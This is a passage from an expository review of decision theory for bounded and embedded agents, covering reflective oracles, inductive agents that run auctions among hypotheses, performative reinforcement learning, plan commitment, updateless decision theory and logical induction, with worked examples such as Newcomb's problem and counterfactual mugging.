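No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce successive guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities. There is no general way to tell how close the current guess is. Wyeth and colleagues show that all their results hold for limit-computable strategies, so they assume less computing power than a fully general oracle has, but far more than a bounded agent has before it must decide.

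Wyeth and colleagues also apply the result to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Unlike AIXI, it treats its own policy as unknown, predicts its later actions from its past ones, and picks the next action that looks best given that prediction. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's real policy was among those it considered possible, and Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of policies for which this is true.

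They find it hard to justify assuming that different players share an oracle, since two people could settle on different fixed points. A shared oracle is more plausible when a single agent predicts itself, because the agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about both itself and the world.

### Predicting actions and observations together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the world, so it cannot treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. A more integrated agent would use one model to predict its actions and observations as a single sequence.

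Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show what can go wrong if such an agent uses the standard universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. Suppose the world repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the agent's probability that the next observation will match its action never converges to 1. These sequences are not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce one. But the agent's decision rule is not computable either, so the rule lies outside the hypotheses the agent considers. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective oracles as a neat solution, although the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power.

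*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a full theory of agents with a single model, in which each hypothesis describes a "universe" that includes the agent. The model must give every action a nonzero probability, because the agent evaluates actions by conditioning on them. Everitt and colleagues had imposed the same requirement, and accepted that it would make the model uncertain about actions that the agent's real policy determines.

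In this theory, the agent's choice can be evidence about what other agents will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, an agent with credence r that the other player will make the same choice expects a payoff of 2r from cooperating and r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r from defecting, so it cooperates when r is above 3/4. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses makes high values of r natural, because a universe that runs one program twice has a shorter description than one that runs two unrelated programs. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* reason causally, so they would defect.

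Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can support such agents, and also introduce a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. It answers questions about one particular predictor, such as "Given this history, is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than p?" The predictor is a weighted average over programs that can consult the same oracle, so it predicts worlds containing agents that use its predictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one such predictor exists for each suitable prior, though there may be several. Unlike a reflective oracle, the new oracle gives no arbitrary weight to outputs of programs that never stop. However, all the agents have to share a prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

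The agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best by its own beliefs and its experience does not contradict them. Its beliefs about actions it doesn't take can still be false. For example, an agent might always defect because it wrongly believes that its twin would defect even if it cooperated.

An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may also never choose as well as one that plans without limit. Catt and colleagues had hoped that always looking one step ahead would eventually be enough. As the agent learned that its later selves also look one step ahead, its predictions would come to include two steps of planning, then three, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues give a counterexample for any fixed number of steps, drawing on earlier work about agents with dogmatic beliefs that certain actions lead to catastrophe.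 They prove that an agent does eventually choose as well as an unlimited planner if it keeps looking further ahead and calculating more accurately forever, but a bounded agent would run out of computing power.

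## Can an agent learn to choose well without knowing its own choice?

Reflective oracles let an agent predict its own choices correctly, but no bounded agent has one. Oesterheld and colleagues propose an agent that doesn't need to predict a choice before making it. It faces a series of decisions and keeps track of which advice has worked well.

### Choices, estimates and promises

In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory does not assume that there is any fact about this. The agent also estimates the reward it is about to receive.

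The agent has a list of *hypotheses*. Each is a program that, in every round, recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The list can contain whatever the agent is willing to consider, such as all programs that run within some time limit. A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or inductive agent for short, meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
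- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of (reward − promise) over these tests. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

Neither condition is enough alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 never has to test a hypothesis, because none can promise more. An agent that meets both conditions has to estimate at least as much reward as any reliable hypothesis promises, and then choose well enough to receive at least what it estimated.

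A simpler learner, without promises, would try several policies and follow the one with the highest average reward. It could choose a worse policy if it tested them on different kinds of days. Suppose the options are 0.2 and 0.4 on poor days and 0.6 and 0.9 on good days, and the reward equals the number chosen. One policy always takes the larger number. Another does the same on poor days but takes the 0.6 on good days. If the learner tests the first policy only on poor days and the second only on good days, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so it follows the second. With promises, the first policy can promise 0.9 on a good day, and the agent cannot keep rejecting that promise without testing it on such days.

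Choosing the tests at random would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that works without randomness. They point out that any fixed schedule of tests is biased for some sequence of problems.

### An auction between hypotheses

One way to build an inductive agent is to hold an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has play money, and in every round it bids the reward it promises or all its money, whichever is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's share adds up to an unlimited amount over time.

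Suppose that in every round the agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Action a0 gives a reward of 1/2. Action a1 gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses a0 and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets nothing whenever it takes a1. Of two hypotheses, "Cautious" recommends a0 and promises 0.5, and "Bold" recommends a1 and promises 1. Each starts with 1 and receives an allowance of 0.3/n after round n.

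| Round | Cautious bids | Bold bids | Agent takes | Reward | Bold's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | a1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | a0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | a0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | a1 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.075 | a0 | 0.5 | 0.135 |

Cautious gets back exactly what it pays, so it can bid 0.5 forever. Bold loses its whole bid whenever it wins, then has to wait until its allowance adds up to more than 0.5. It next wins in rounds 20, 104 and 549, and each wait is about five times as long as the one before. In the first 1,000 rounds, the agent takes a1 only five times and earns an average of just under 0.5.

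Any inductive agent that covers Cautious ends up choosing this way, whether or not it uses an auction. Following Cautious always yields the promised reward, so its record never falls, and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2 from some round onwards, and its average reward must be at least 1/2 in the long run. Since a1 gives no reward when taken, the agent must take a0 with limiting frequency 1.

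The contradiction that defeated the logically omniscient agent does not arise, because this agent never asks what a1 is worth while it takes a0.

### Many bets on pi

Oesterheld and colleagues also use a repeated version of the bet on pi. In round t, the agent chooses between the value of the 2^t-th binary digit of pi and a sure payment x_t, which varies from round to round.

1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x_t. It keeps its promises, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x_t.
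2. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, those it tests average 0.5, and the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent cannot go on rejecting it, so its estimate must eventually be at least 0.49.
3. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent's estimate must be at least 0.5 or x_t, whichever is larger.
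4. The agent must also earn that much on average. If it cannot predict the digits, it can do so only by taking the digit when x_t is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x_t is above 0.5, except in a vanishing share of rounds.

So when the sure payment is 0.6, the agent learns to take it. It reaches the intuitively right answer without having a credence about any digit.

### Guarantees and computing power

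Both examples are instances of general theorems. Suppose that in each round the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least some known amount whenever the agent takes it. Then, in the long run, its average reward is at least the average of those amounts. If it can always choose a guaranteed sum, nobody can keep extracting money from it. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking only the opaque box pays $1,000,000 every time, so the agent learns to take one box.

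A second theorem covers options whose payoffs look random to the agent, meaning that no method within its computing limits can pick out rounds in which the payoffs average more or less than expected. The agent's average reward is at least the mean payoff of any such option.

An inductive agent needs only slightly more computing power than its hypotheses. It has to run them and find the highest bid in the auction. It can start with a few hypotheses and add others as slowly as its designer likes, so the extra work can grow arbitrarily slowly. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld contrasted this with the algorithm for logical induction, which has to search for a set of prices that balance one another.

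The agent needs the extra computing power. If it could run within its hypotheses' time limit, one of them could calculate the agent's estimate and choice, recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1. That promise would exceed the agent's estimate whenever the estimate was below 1, but the agent would never test it, because it would never take the recommended option. This is the diagonal argument again, and here it implies that no hypothesis on the list can predict everything the agent does.

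### When two such agents meet

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two inductive agents playing a game against each other can learn to come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player can guarantee itself only 1, by defecting, so the agents can settle on cooperation.

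Each agent cares only about its current reward, so fear of retaliation does not explain why they cooperate. The proof works by scheduling the agents' tests of defection in the same rounds. Suppose both agents estimate a reward of 1.5 and cooperate in most rounds. A hypothesis that recommends defecting predicts a reward of 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. But each agent tests such hypotheses only in occasional rounds when the other also defects, so it receives only 1. The hypothesis's record falls by 2 with each test, so the agent is allowed to keep rejecting it.

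The theorem therefore shows that inductive agents may cooperate, but not that they usually will. Oesterheld told AXRP that an agent playing an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because any hypothesis that wins the agent's auction by recommending defection also wins the copy's. If the agents differ, a hypothesis might base its recommendation on something only one agent can see, such as the colour of one pixel in a camera image, so that this agent defects while the other cooperates. In Oesterheld's experiments the agents generally learned to defect, though the hypotheses were simple and did nothing to coordinate. He remained unsure whether cooperation can arise without fine-tuning.

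### Regret about options not taken

Learners of this kind are more commonly judged by their regret, which is the gap between the reward they got and what they would have got by always following the best of a set of experts. Suppose a novice chess player gets advice from ten people, one of whom is a grandmaster. If the novice's average regret per game falls to zero, the novice eventually does at least as well as someone who always follows the grandmaster. Low regret is a sensible goal if opponents' moves do not depend on how the novice chooses between advisers.

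In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, however, an agent that does not randomise cannot meet this standard. Suppose it takes a0 in a share f of rounds, for an average reward of f/2. Always taking a0 would have earned an average of 1/2, and always taking a1 would have earned f if the predictions of the agent's choices had stayed the same. The agent's average regret is the larger of these two amounts minus f/2. The lowest possible regret is 1/4, when f is 1/2 and the agent's average reward is also 1/4. The inductive agent almost always takes a0, so its regret and reward are both twice as large.

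The agent could bring its regret down to zero by making random choices that the environment cannot predict. But an agent with low regret can still get a low reward. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a problem in which two options always give the same reward, but that reward rises from 1/4 to 3/4 as the agent's probability of choosing the first option rises from 0 to 1. Every policy has zero regret, whether it gets 3/4 or 1/4. An inductive agent that does not randomise gets 3/4 whenever it takes the first option, so it learns to take it.

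Regret minimisers also usually learn to follow the single best expert, whereas the auction lets a hypothesis specialise in a kind of problem that comes up once in 10,000 rounds and bid nothing the rest of the time.

### Learners that change what they learn about

Standard machine-learning methods can also run into problems when an environment reacts to how an agent chooses. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, 2021) studied agents that learn a value for each action from the rewards it has brought, and mostly take the action with the highest value. Their example is a self-driving car that switches at random between careful and aggressive driving during a trial. If other drivers don't know which style the car is using, the trial may favour careful driving. But once many such cars drive carefully all the time, other drivers learn that they can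 cut in front of these cars, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than the trial suggested.

Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner, if it explores enough, can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one whose actions all look best given that the agent follows it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking it alone, and the other box always holds 5. An agent that always takes only the opaque box gets 10. But under any fixed policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one, so the learner can converge only to taking both, which gives it a reward of 5.

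Rare random experiments mislead the learner, as in Garrabrant's version of the problem, because taking both boxes pays 15 while the predictor still expects it to take one. An inductive agent that does not randomise takes both boxes with probability 0 or 1 in every round. If the predictor foresees its tests, a test of taking both boxes pays 5, and a hypothesis that predicted 15 loses money. The advantage of not randomising disappears if the predictor knows only the agent's habits.

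Some learners never converge. In Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts the traveller's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, which gives an expected reward of 5. A common type of learner takes the action it currently values most, except in a small and shrinking share of trials, when it chooses at random. It cannot converge because it never mixes evenly. At any moment it strongly favours one city, where Death is probably waiting, so its expected reward approaches 0.

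A learner can do better if it gives actions of similar value similar probabilities. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, such learners reliably found the right mixture in simulations if they became more sensitive to small differences in value slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem where such learners almost surely never converge. Its only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but a learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it.

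Simulated learners kept switching between actions when they played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied their probabilities, with losses counting ten times as much as wins. For learners that take the highest-valued action, each cycle lasted longer than the one before, so even the share of rounds spent on each action did not seem to settle. Bell and colleagues could not prove that this continues forever. They suggest that estimating the value of whole policies instead would avoid the problem in principle, but say it is unclear how practical this would be.

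More recent work studies this dependence on the agent's policy under the name *performative reinforcement learning*. A policy is *stable* if it is the best response to the environment it creates, so stability is close to ratifiability. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the more ambitious goal of finding the policy that receives the most reward when its effect on the environment is taken into account, and this goal would favour taking one box.

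Even stability is not always possible. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies agents that pick a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. Even if the environment reacts abruptly, some mixture is always at least locally stable, meaning that small changes of policy bring no improvement on average. But Mandal gives an example in which, for every mixture, some quite different policy looks clearly better. This can happen because a different policy may lead to situations that the agent's present policies seldom reach. The agent can get close to full stability if its policy has only a limited effect on how one situation leads to another.

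### The price of learning by trial

An inductive agent never stops testing hypotheses that promise more reward than it expects. A logical inductor can test a new trader by letting it make tiny bets that hardly move the prices. Oesterheld pointed out on the AXRP podcast that decisions don't allow this. If a friend says you should exercise more, you won't find out whether the advice is good by ignoring it. To test a hypothesis that recommends a disastrous decision, an agent has to make that decision, so the button that destroys the world is as dangerous to an inductive agent as to any other agent that must explore.

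The guarantees also hold only in the limit. How fast the agent learns depends on how soon a good hypothesis gets enough money to win, and how much money the agent gives bad ones in the meantime. Giving every hypothesis a large allowance would let good ones win sooner, but it would also let bad ones win more often, so the agent would make more foolish choices.

The two conditions don't restrict what the agent does in any finite number of rounds. The agent may choose anything the first time it sees a bet on pi, and the conditions provide no guidance on any lease to a tenant who signs only a few in a lifetime.

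The tenant faces another difficulty because a lease affects later decisions. Inductive agents judge each choice only by its immediate reward. If a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 days, the agent still learns to take it. One remedy is to treat a policy for a fixed stretch of time as a single option, whose reward is the total over that stretch. The agent then needs many similar stretches to learn from.

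Alternatively, hypotheses could bid on the total of all later rewards, with distant rewards counting for less, and collect those rewards as they arrive. Oesterheld thinks this would probably work, but with complications. If a hypothesis has a good plan for the next 100 steps, a bad hypothesis may still outbid it at step 50 and ruin the plan, so the good hypothesis has to bid less at the start.

*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers selling whole sequences of actions in a single auction. If the owner of a plan never has to sell it, a hypothesis that starts rich can buy long plans cheaply and use the income to keep better hypotheses out. But if the owner has to sell to anyone who offers more than it paid, other hypotheses can buy the plans that are succeeding, leaving the owner with those that are failing.

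Suppose an action leads to a coin toss and then pays 15 for heads or 5 for tails, an average of 10. A sensible hypothesis buys the plan for 10. If the coin lands heads, a "hyena" buys it for 11 and collects the 15. If it lands tails, the hyena makes no offer and the first hypothesis gets 5. On average the first hypothesis gets back (11 + 5)/2 = 8, so it will bid no more than 8 in future, and the agent may choose another action worth only 9. The first hypothesis could protect itself by stating a separate price for each result of the coin toss. But it would then have to track every event that might change the plan's value, even though the original choice required only the average.

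## When should an agent keep to a plan made before it finished thinking?

Auctions between hypotheses handle long plans badly because a new bidder can take over halfway through. People avoid some of this trouble by committing to a decision. A tenant who has decided to stay for two years can buy a sofa and stop reading job advertisements without considering every job that might come up. But a bounded agent keeps thinking after it makes a plan, and it may conclude that the plan was a mistake.

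### Plans that save thought

The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that shape an agent's later reasoning. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns this account into a design for an artificial agent. It starts from the fact that deliberation takes time. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that make the agent's assumptions false.

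Suppose someone has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon. They now have to work out how to get there, and they can ignore any option that would make them miss it. They can also assume they will be at the meeting when they plan the rest of the day. This prediction about themselves comes from their decision, so they don't have to work backwards through every later choice to reach it.

A plan can do all this while leaving most details open. Someone can plan to buy a book without deciding how to pay. They can also plan to spend all their cash at lunch, since they could buy the book with a card. The lunch plan would conflict with a more specific plan to pay cash for the book.

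A plan saves thought only if the agent seldom reconsiders it. But the agent made the plan without knowing everything that would happen, so it has to reconsider sometimes. The agent that Bratman and colleagues describe ignores any option that conflicts with its plans unless the option meets a condition set in advance. Their example is Rosie, a robot on its way to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer display. If Rosie finds that the contrast is simply turned off, it should reconsider, because turning it up is much cheaper. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, comparing repair with replacement may take more time than the better option saves. If there is a slightly better spare tube on the site, Rosie may do best to ignore it and get on to the next job, even if it would have chosen that tube after thinking about it.

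No design gets every such case right. An agent that deliberated only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change would have to know the result beforehand, and Bratman and colleagues note that it might as well adopt the new option without deliberating. A designer can only adjust how readily the agent reconsiders, and an agent that reconsiders less readily will waste less time on deliberation but miss more opportunities.

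### Keeping to a plan that now looks worse

Rosie keeps to its plan by not reconsidering it. It is harder to justify keeping to a plan after reconsidering it and finding something better. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended doing so in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), calling it *resolute choice*. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan. In the Sirens example, a resolute sailor would sail past the island without a rope and get 10, instead of making the detour for 6.

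Resolve can also help an agent when someone else predicts what it will do. *UDT1.01* describes a standard example in which a driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and offers a lift only after predicting that the hitchhiker will pay $10,000 once they reach town. By then the hitchhiker is safe and gains nothing more by paying. A resolute hitchhiker would pay anyway, so the driver offers the lift.

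Critics reply that this shows only that being resolute is useful, and that handing over the money is still irrational. Causal decision theorists make a similar reply about Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that you should try to do as well as you can in your present situation. His *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes even in a version of Newcomb's problem where both are transparent and almost everyone who takes just one leaves with $1,000,000.

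Bratman takes a position between these two. He judges habits of not reconsidering by their long-run results, but only for cases where the agent follows the habit without deliberating. An agent that has deliberated and found a better option should not reject it just to keep to the plan. He conjectures, however, that a less restricted view like McClennen's may better suit people designing artificial planners with limited resources.

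Another, more ordinary reason for a bounded agent to keep to a plan is that its new conclusion may be less reliable than the old one. If the tenant took a week to decide and ten minutes to change their mind, the plan may be the better guide. This reason doesn't apply to the hitchhiker, who can be quite sure that keeping the money is now the better option.

### Acting as if one had committed

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), goes further than resolute choice. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what it now knows, even if it never made any such plan.

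The theory has two main versions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the first, UDT 1.0, as a rule that picks one action at a time:

π\*(o) = arg max_a E[u | π\*(o) = a]

Here π\* is the agent's policy, o is what it has observed, a is an action and u is utility. The expectation E uses the agent's *prior*, meaning its credences before it observed anything. The second version, UDT 1.1, picks the whole policy π at once:

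π\* = arg max_π E[u | π\* = π]

An updateless agent still uses what it observes, because its policy can assign different actions to different observations. In one of Dai's examples, an agent must state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn is red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. The best policy is to state the share of red balls remaining, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Ordinary updating gives the same answers.

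The philosopher William MacAskill objected, in an exchange with Demski, that the prior is the wrong standard. Someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches over hummus, but who preferred hummus after tasting both, should choose hummus. UDT 1.1 gives the same answer if the prior allows for the tasting, because choosing whichever sandwich tastes better then has a higher expected utility under the prior than always choosing avocado.

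UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second try, and asks it to choose again. The agent knows it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing if the two presses differ.

Suppose that on each try the agent has credence q that it presses green on the other try, whatever it does on this one. Pressing green is then worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q), so it presses red if q is below 1/3. An agent that expects to press red on the other try therefore presses red both times and gets $5. Its expectation is correct, so the agent has no reason to revise it.

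UDT 1.1 compares all four policies and presses green both times. Dai had assumed that choosing the best action for each observation would produce the best policy, and proposed UDT 1.1 in 2010 after finding a counterexample.

The improvement requires far more computation. Suppose an agent sees one of ten possible observations each day for three days, and takes one of two actions after each. It could face 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 situations, so it has 2^1,110 possible policies, a number with 335 digits. Backward induction normally avoids comparing them all, but it can fail if a predictor's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. As *UDT1.01* points out, an environment could reward one exact policy and punish every other. A faster method therefore needs an assumption about which kinds of predictors exist.

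### Paying after the coin has landed

Updateless agents differ most clearly from others in *counterfactual mugging*, a problem Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

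Paying now simply loses $10, so causal and evidential decision theorists refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays. If the probability of heads is h, the policy is worth

100(1 − h) − 10h = 100 − 110h,

which is positive when h is below 10/11, or about 0.91.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows only low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on low cards and $1 on high ones, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability is always 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. She can keep a high card secret only if she would also hide a low one, even though hiding a low card costs her 25 cents.

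How much an updateless agent should rely on new evidence depends on what the predictor does with that evidence. Demski and colleagues consider a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and let the agent watch some practice tosses. If the first ten all land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 11/12. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten tosses, the agent should refuse to pay, because 11/12 is more than 10/11. If the predictor instead pays out according to how likely the agent was to pay across all the practice tosses it could have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw.

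*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating such payments as cooperation with one's past self. This may persuade someone who agreed to the deal before the toss, but it is less convincing for an agent that first heard of the deal after the coin landed, because its past self never agreed to pay.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Suppose the predictor uses a distant binary digit of pi instead, with 0 counting as heads and 1 as tails. An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives each outcome a credence of 0.5, so it values a policy of paying at $45, as before. It then computes the digit and finds a 0. Its credence in heads is now 1, which is above 10/11, so by its current credences it should refuse to pay.

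With a coin, the agent can go back to a prior under which tails was a real possibility, but the digit's other value was logically impossible even when the agent considered it possible. A logically omniscient agent always gave the digit's actual value a credence of 1, so it refuses to pay even if it is updateless. A bounded agent pays only if it relies on a credence it had because it hadn't finished thinking. The predictor's task is also harder with the digit, because if the digit is 1, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done on finding that it was 0, which is a logical counterfactual.

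There is still an argument for paying. If an agent expects 100 such offers, each on a different remote digit, always paying would cost it about $500 and bring in about $5,000. This argument is weaker for a digit that is easy to compute, because to value paying at $45, the agent would have to use beliefs it held before it had done even simple arithmetic, and those beliefs may be wrong about almost everything else.

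### No prior to return to

The first obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. The second is that no one knows how to make a logical inductor updateless about its own computations. Garrabrant's example again has a $5 note and a $10 note, along with a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit, but a much more powerful predictor does not. The agent gets a large extra reward, say $100, if the bit is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would take the $5 if the bit were 0.

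The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, for an average of (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50. An agent that chooses by a logical inductor's prices learns to take the $10 every time, and gets $10. When the bit is 0, no reward depends on the prediction, so the $10 is better. When the bit is 1, the $10 is also better, because the agent's choice doesn't affect what it would have done if the bit were 0. Before it learns the bit, though, the agent would want to commit to the best policy.

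A Bayesian agent could solve this by choosing a policy from its prior, but a logical inductor has no suitable prior. Its early prices can be almost anything, and Demski and colleagues call the resulting prior "terrible". Its later prices are also not its early prices conditioned on evidence. Garrabrant says that universal inductors, an earlier attempt to supply a prior, do not work for this purpose.

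The agent's thoughts are also too extensive for it to describe in advance. A bounded agent's policy has to specify what to do after each possible course of thinking, so Demski and colleagues replace the observation with the agent's full list of beliefs. On any day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence stating all those probabilities is far longer than any sentence on the list, so the inductor assigns it no probability. The agent therefore has no probabilities for the situations its policy must cover.

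### Choosing a policy after a little thought

More thinking can even make an agent worse off. In the *Agent Simulates Predictor* problem, an agent faces Newcomb's two boxes and has much more computing power than the predictor. It can run the predictor's calculation and work out whether the opaque box is full. Once it knows, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. The predictor can't follow all of the agent's reasoning, but it can learn that such agents take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

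*Predictable Exploration* and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, two posts by Demski from 2017, propose that the agent decide in two stages. It first runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the early prices to choose a policy, which is a program that turns later prices into an action. It then runs the inductor for longer and takes the action that the policy outputs for the later prices.

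If the first stage is short enough, the predictor can reproduce it and respond to the policy. The early prices can reflect this because the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will do. The agent therefore chooses to take one box and finds $1,000,000 in it. The same method leads it to pay in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, if the digit is too hard to compute in the first stage. The agent also explores by trying different policies, and more powerful predictors can foresee this, so the agent learns what happens when others expect it to follow a policy.

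An agent that relies on proofs cannot easily do the same. According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, the agent would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's proofs are sound. It is unlikely to manage both. A logical inductor can learn from experience to trust a predictor without checking its proofs.

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick". If the first stage is too short, the agent chooses its policy using nonsensical beliefs. If it is too long, the agent chooses after learning things it should have ignored. Demski offers no principle for choosing the length. The method also seems to fail in the Troll Bridge problem. Even a very short first stage has to grow for the agent's choices to improve, and eventually the agent finds the proof that crossing is bad. The agent is also stuck with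 its early policy unless that policy happens to include a good way of revising itself.

A variant called UDT 2 lets the agent decide how long to think before it chooses a policy. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski observed that this works only if the agent's early beliefs are accurate enough for it to tell how unreliable they are, and logical induction doesn't guarantee even that. He also doubted that updatelessness helps when two updateless agents meet. Each wants to commit to a policy first so that the other has to respond, which he described as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". He still thought agents should be updateless about empirical matters, but no longer thought so about logical ones. He was uncomfortable with this because he doubted that the two kinds of uncertainty are cleanly separate.

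### Treating thoughts as observations

*Understanding Trust* returns to the idea of being updateless about logical matters. It describes Sam Eisenstat's unpublished proposal, *Bayesian logical induction*, which treats a day's thinking as an ordinary observation. Sentences short enough for the market to trade keep their prices, apart from some rounding. Eisenstat then assigns credences to sentences too long to trade, including complete descriptions of the next day's price list.

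These credences have to obey two main rules. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's price list will be Q, its credence in any sentence S must equal S's price in Q. Its credence in S today must also be the average of the prices S might have tomorrow:

P(S) = Σ_Q P(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q(S)

A credence of 0.6 in S is consistent with equal chances that S will cost 80 cents or 40 cents tomorrow. When the new list of prices arrives, the agent updates on it as a Bayesian would update on the weather. An updateless agent could then, in principle, choose a policy that covers every list its thinking might produce.

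Demski and colleagues consider the proposal incomplete, because an agent can obey both rules by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then have given probability 0 to any change that occurred, and its prior would again fail to cover what it later came to think. They also describe an earlier version of updateless decision theory for logical inductors, which Demski developed with Martín Soto in 2023, as "not a very good one".

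Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions on an agent's credences in very long sentences. Its expectation for the sum of two quantities should equal the sum of its expectations for each, and if it believes a general claim, it should believe the claim's instances, however long they are. With conditions like these, an updateless agent might judge what would follow from each action in each state of belief. It might then rely on its later and better thinking unless it had a good reason not to, like the agent that watched the practice tosses. They conjecture that some version of these conditions will be enough for UDT 1.0, but they have not proved it.

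## Why trust decisions that a later self has yet to work out?

When the tenant signs the two-year lease, they leave the decision about the job abroad to a later self, who will know more about the job and will have had longer to think. This can be sensible even if the tenant cannot predict that decision, but they need some reason to believe that the later self will decide well.

In *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss the *Vingean principle*, named after novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. A planner therefore has to rely on a later self without foreseeing its particular choices, by reasoning about how that self decides. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that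 played world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe it would play to win.

The standard theory of choice leaves little room for this kind of trust. In backward induction, an agent works out every later choice before it values the first one. If the agent is logically omniscient, its later self can have more information but cannot reason any better. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that classical Bayesian decision theory is a poor tool for studying the problem. The bounded agent in the two-door example followed the Vingean principle: it entered the room because it expected its later self to find the prize nine times in ten. It still needs a reason to believe that figure.

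### Deferring to one's later credences

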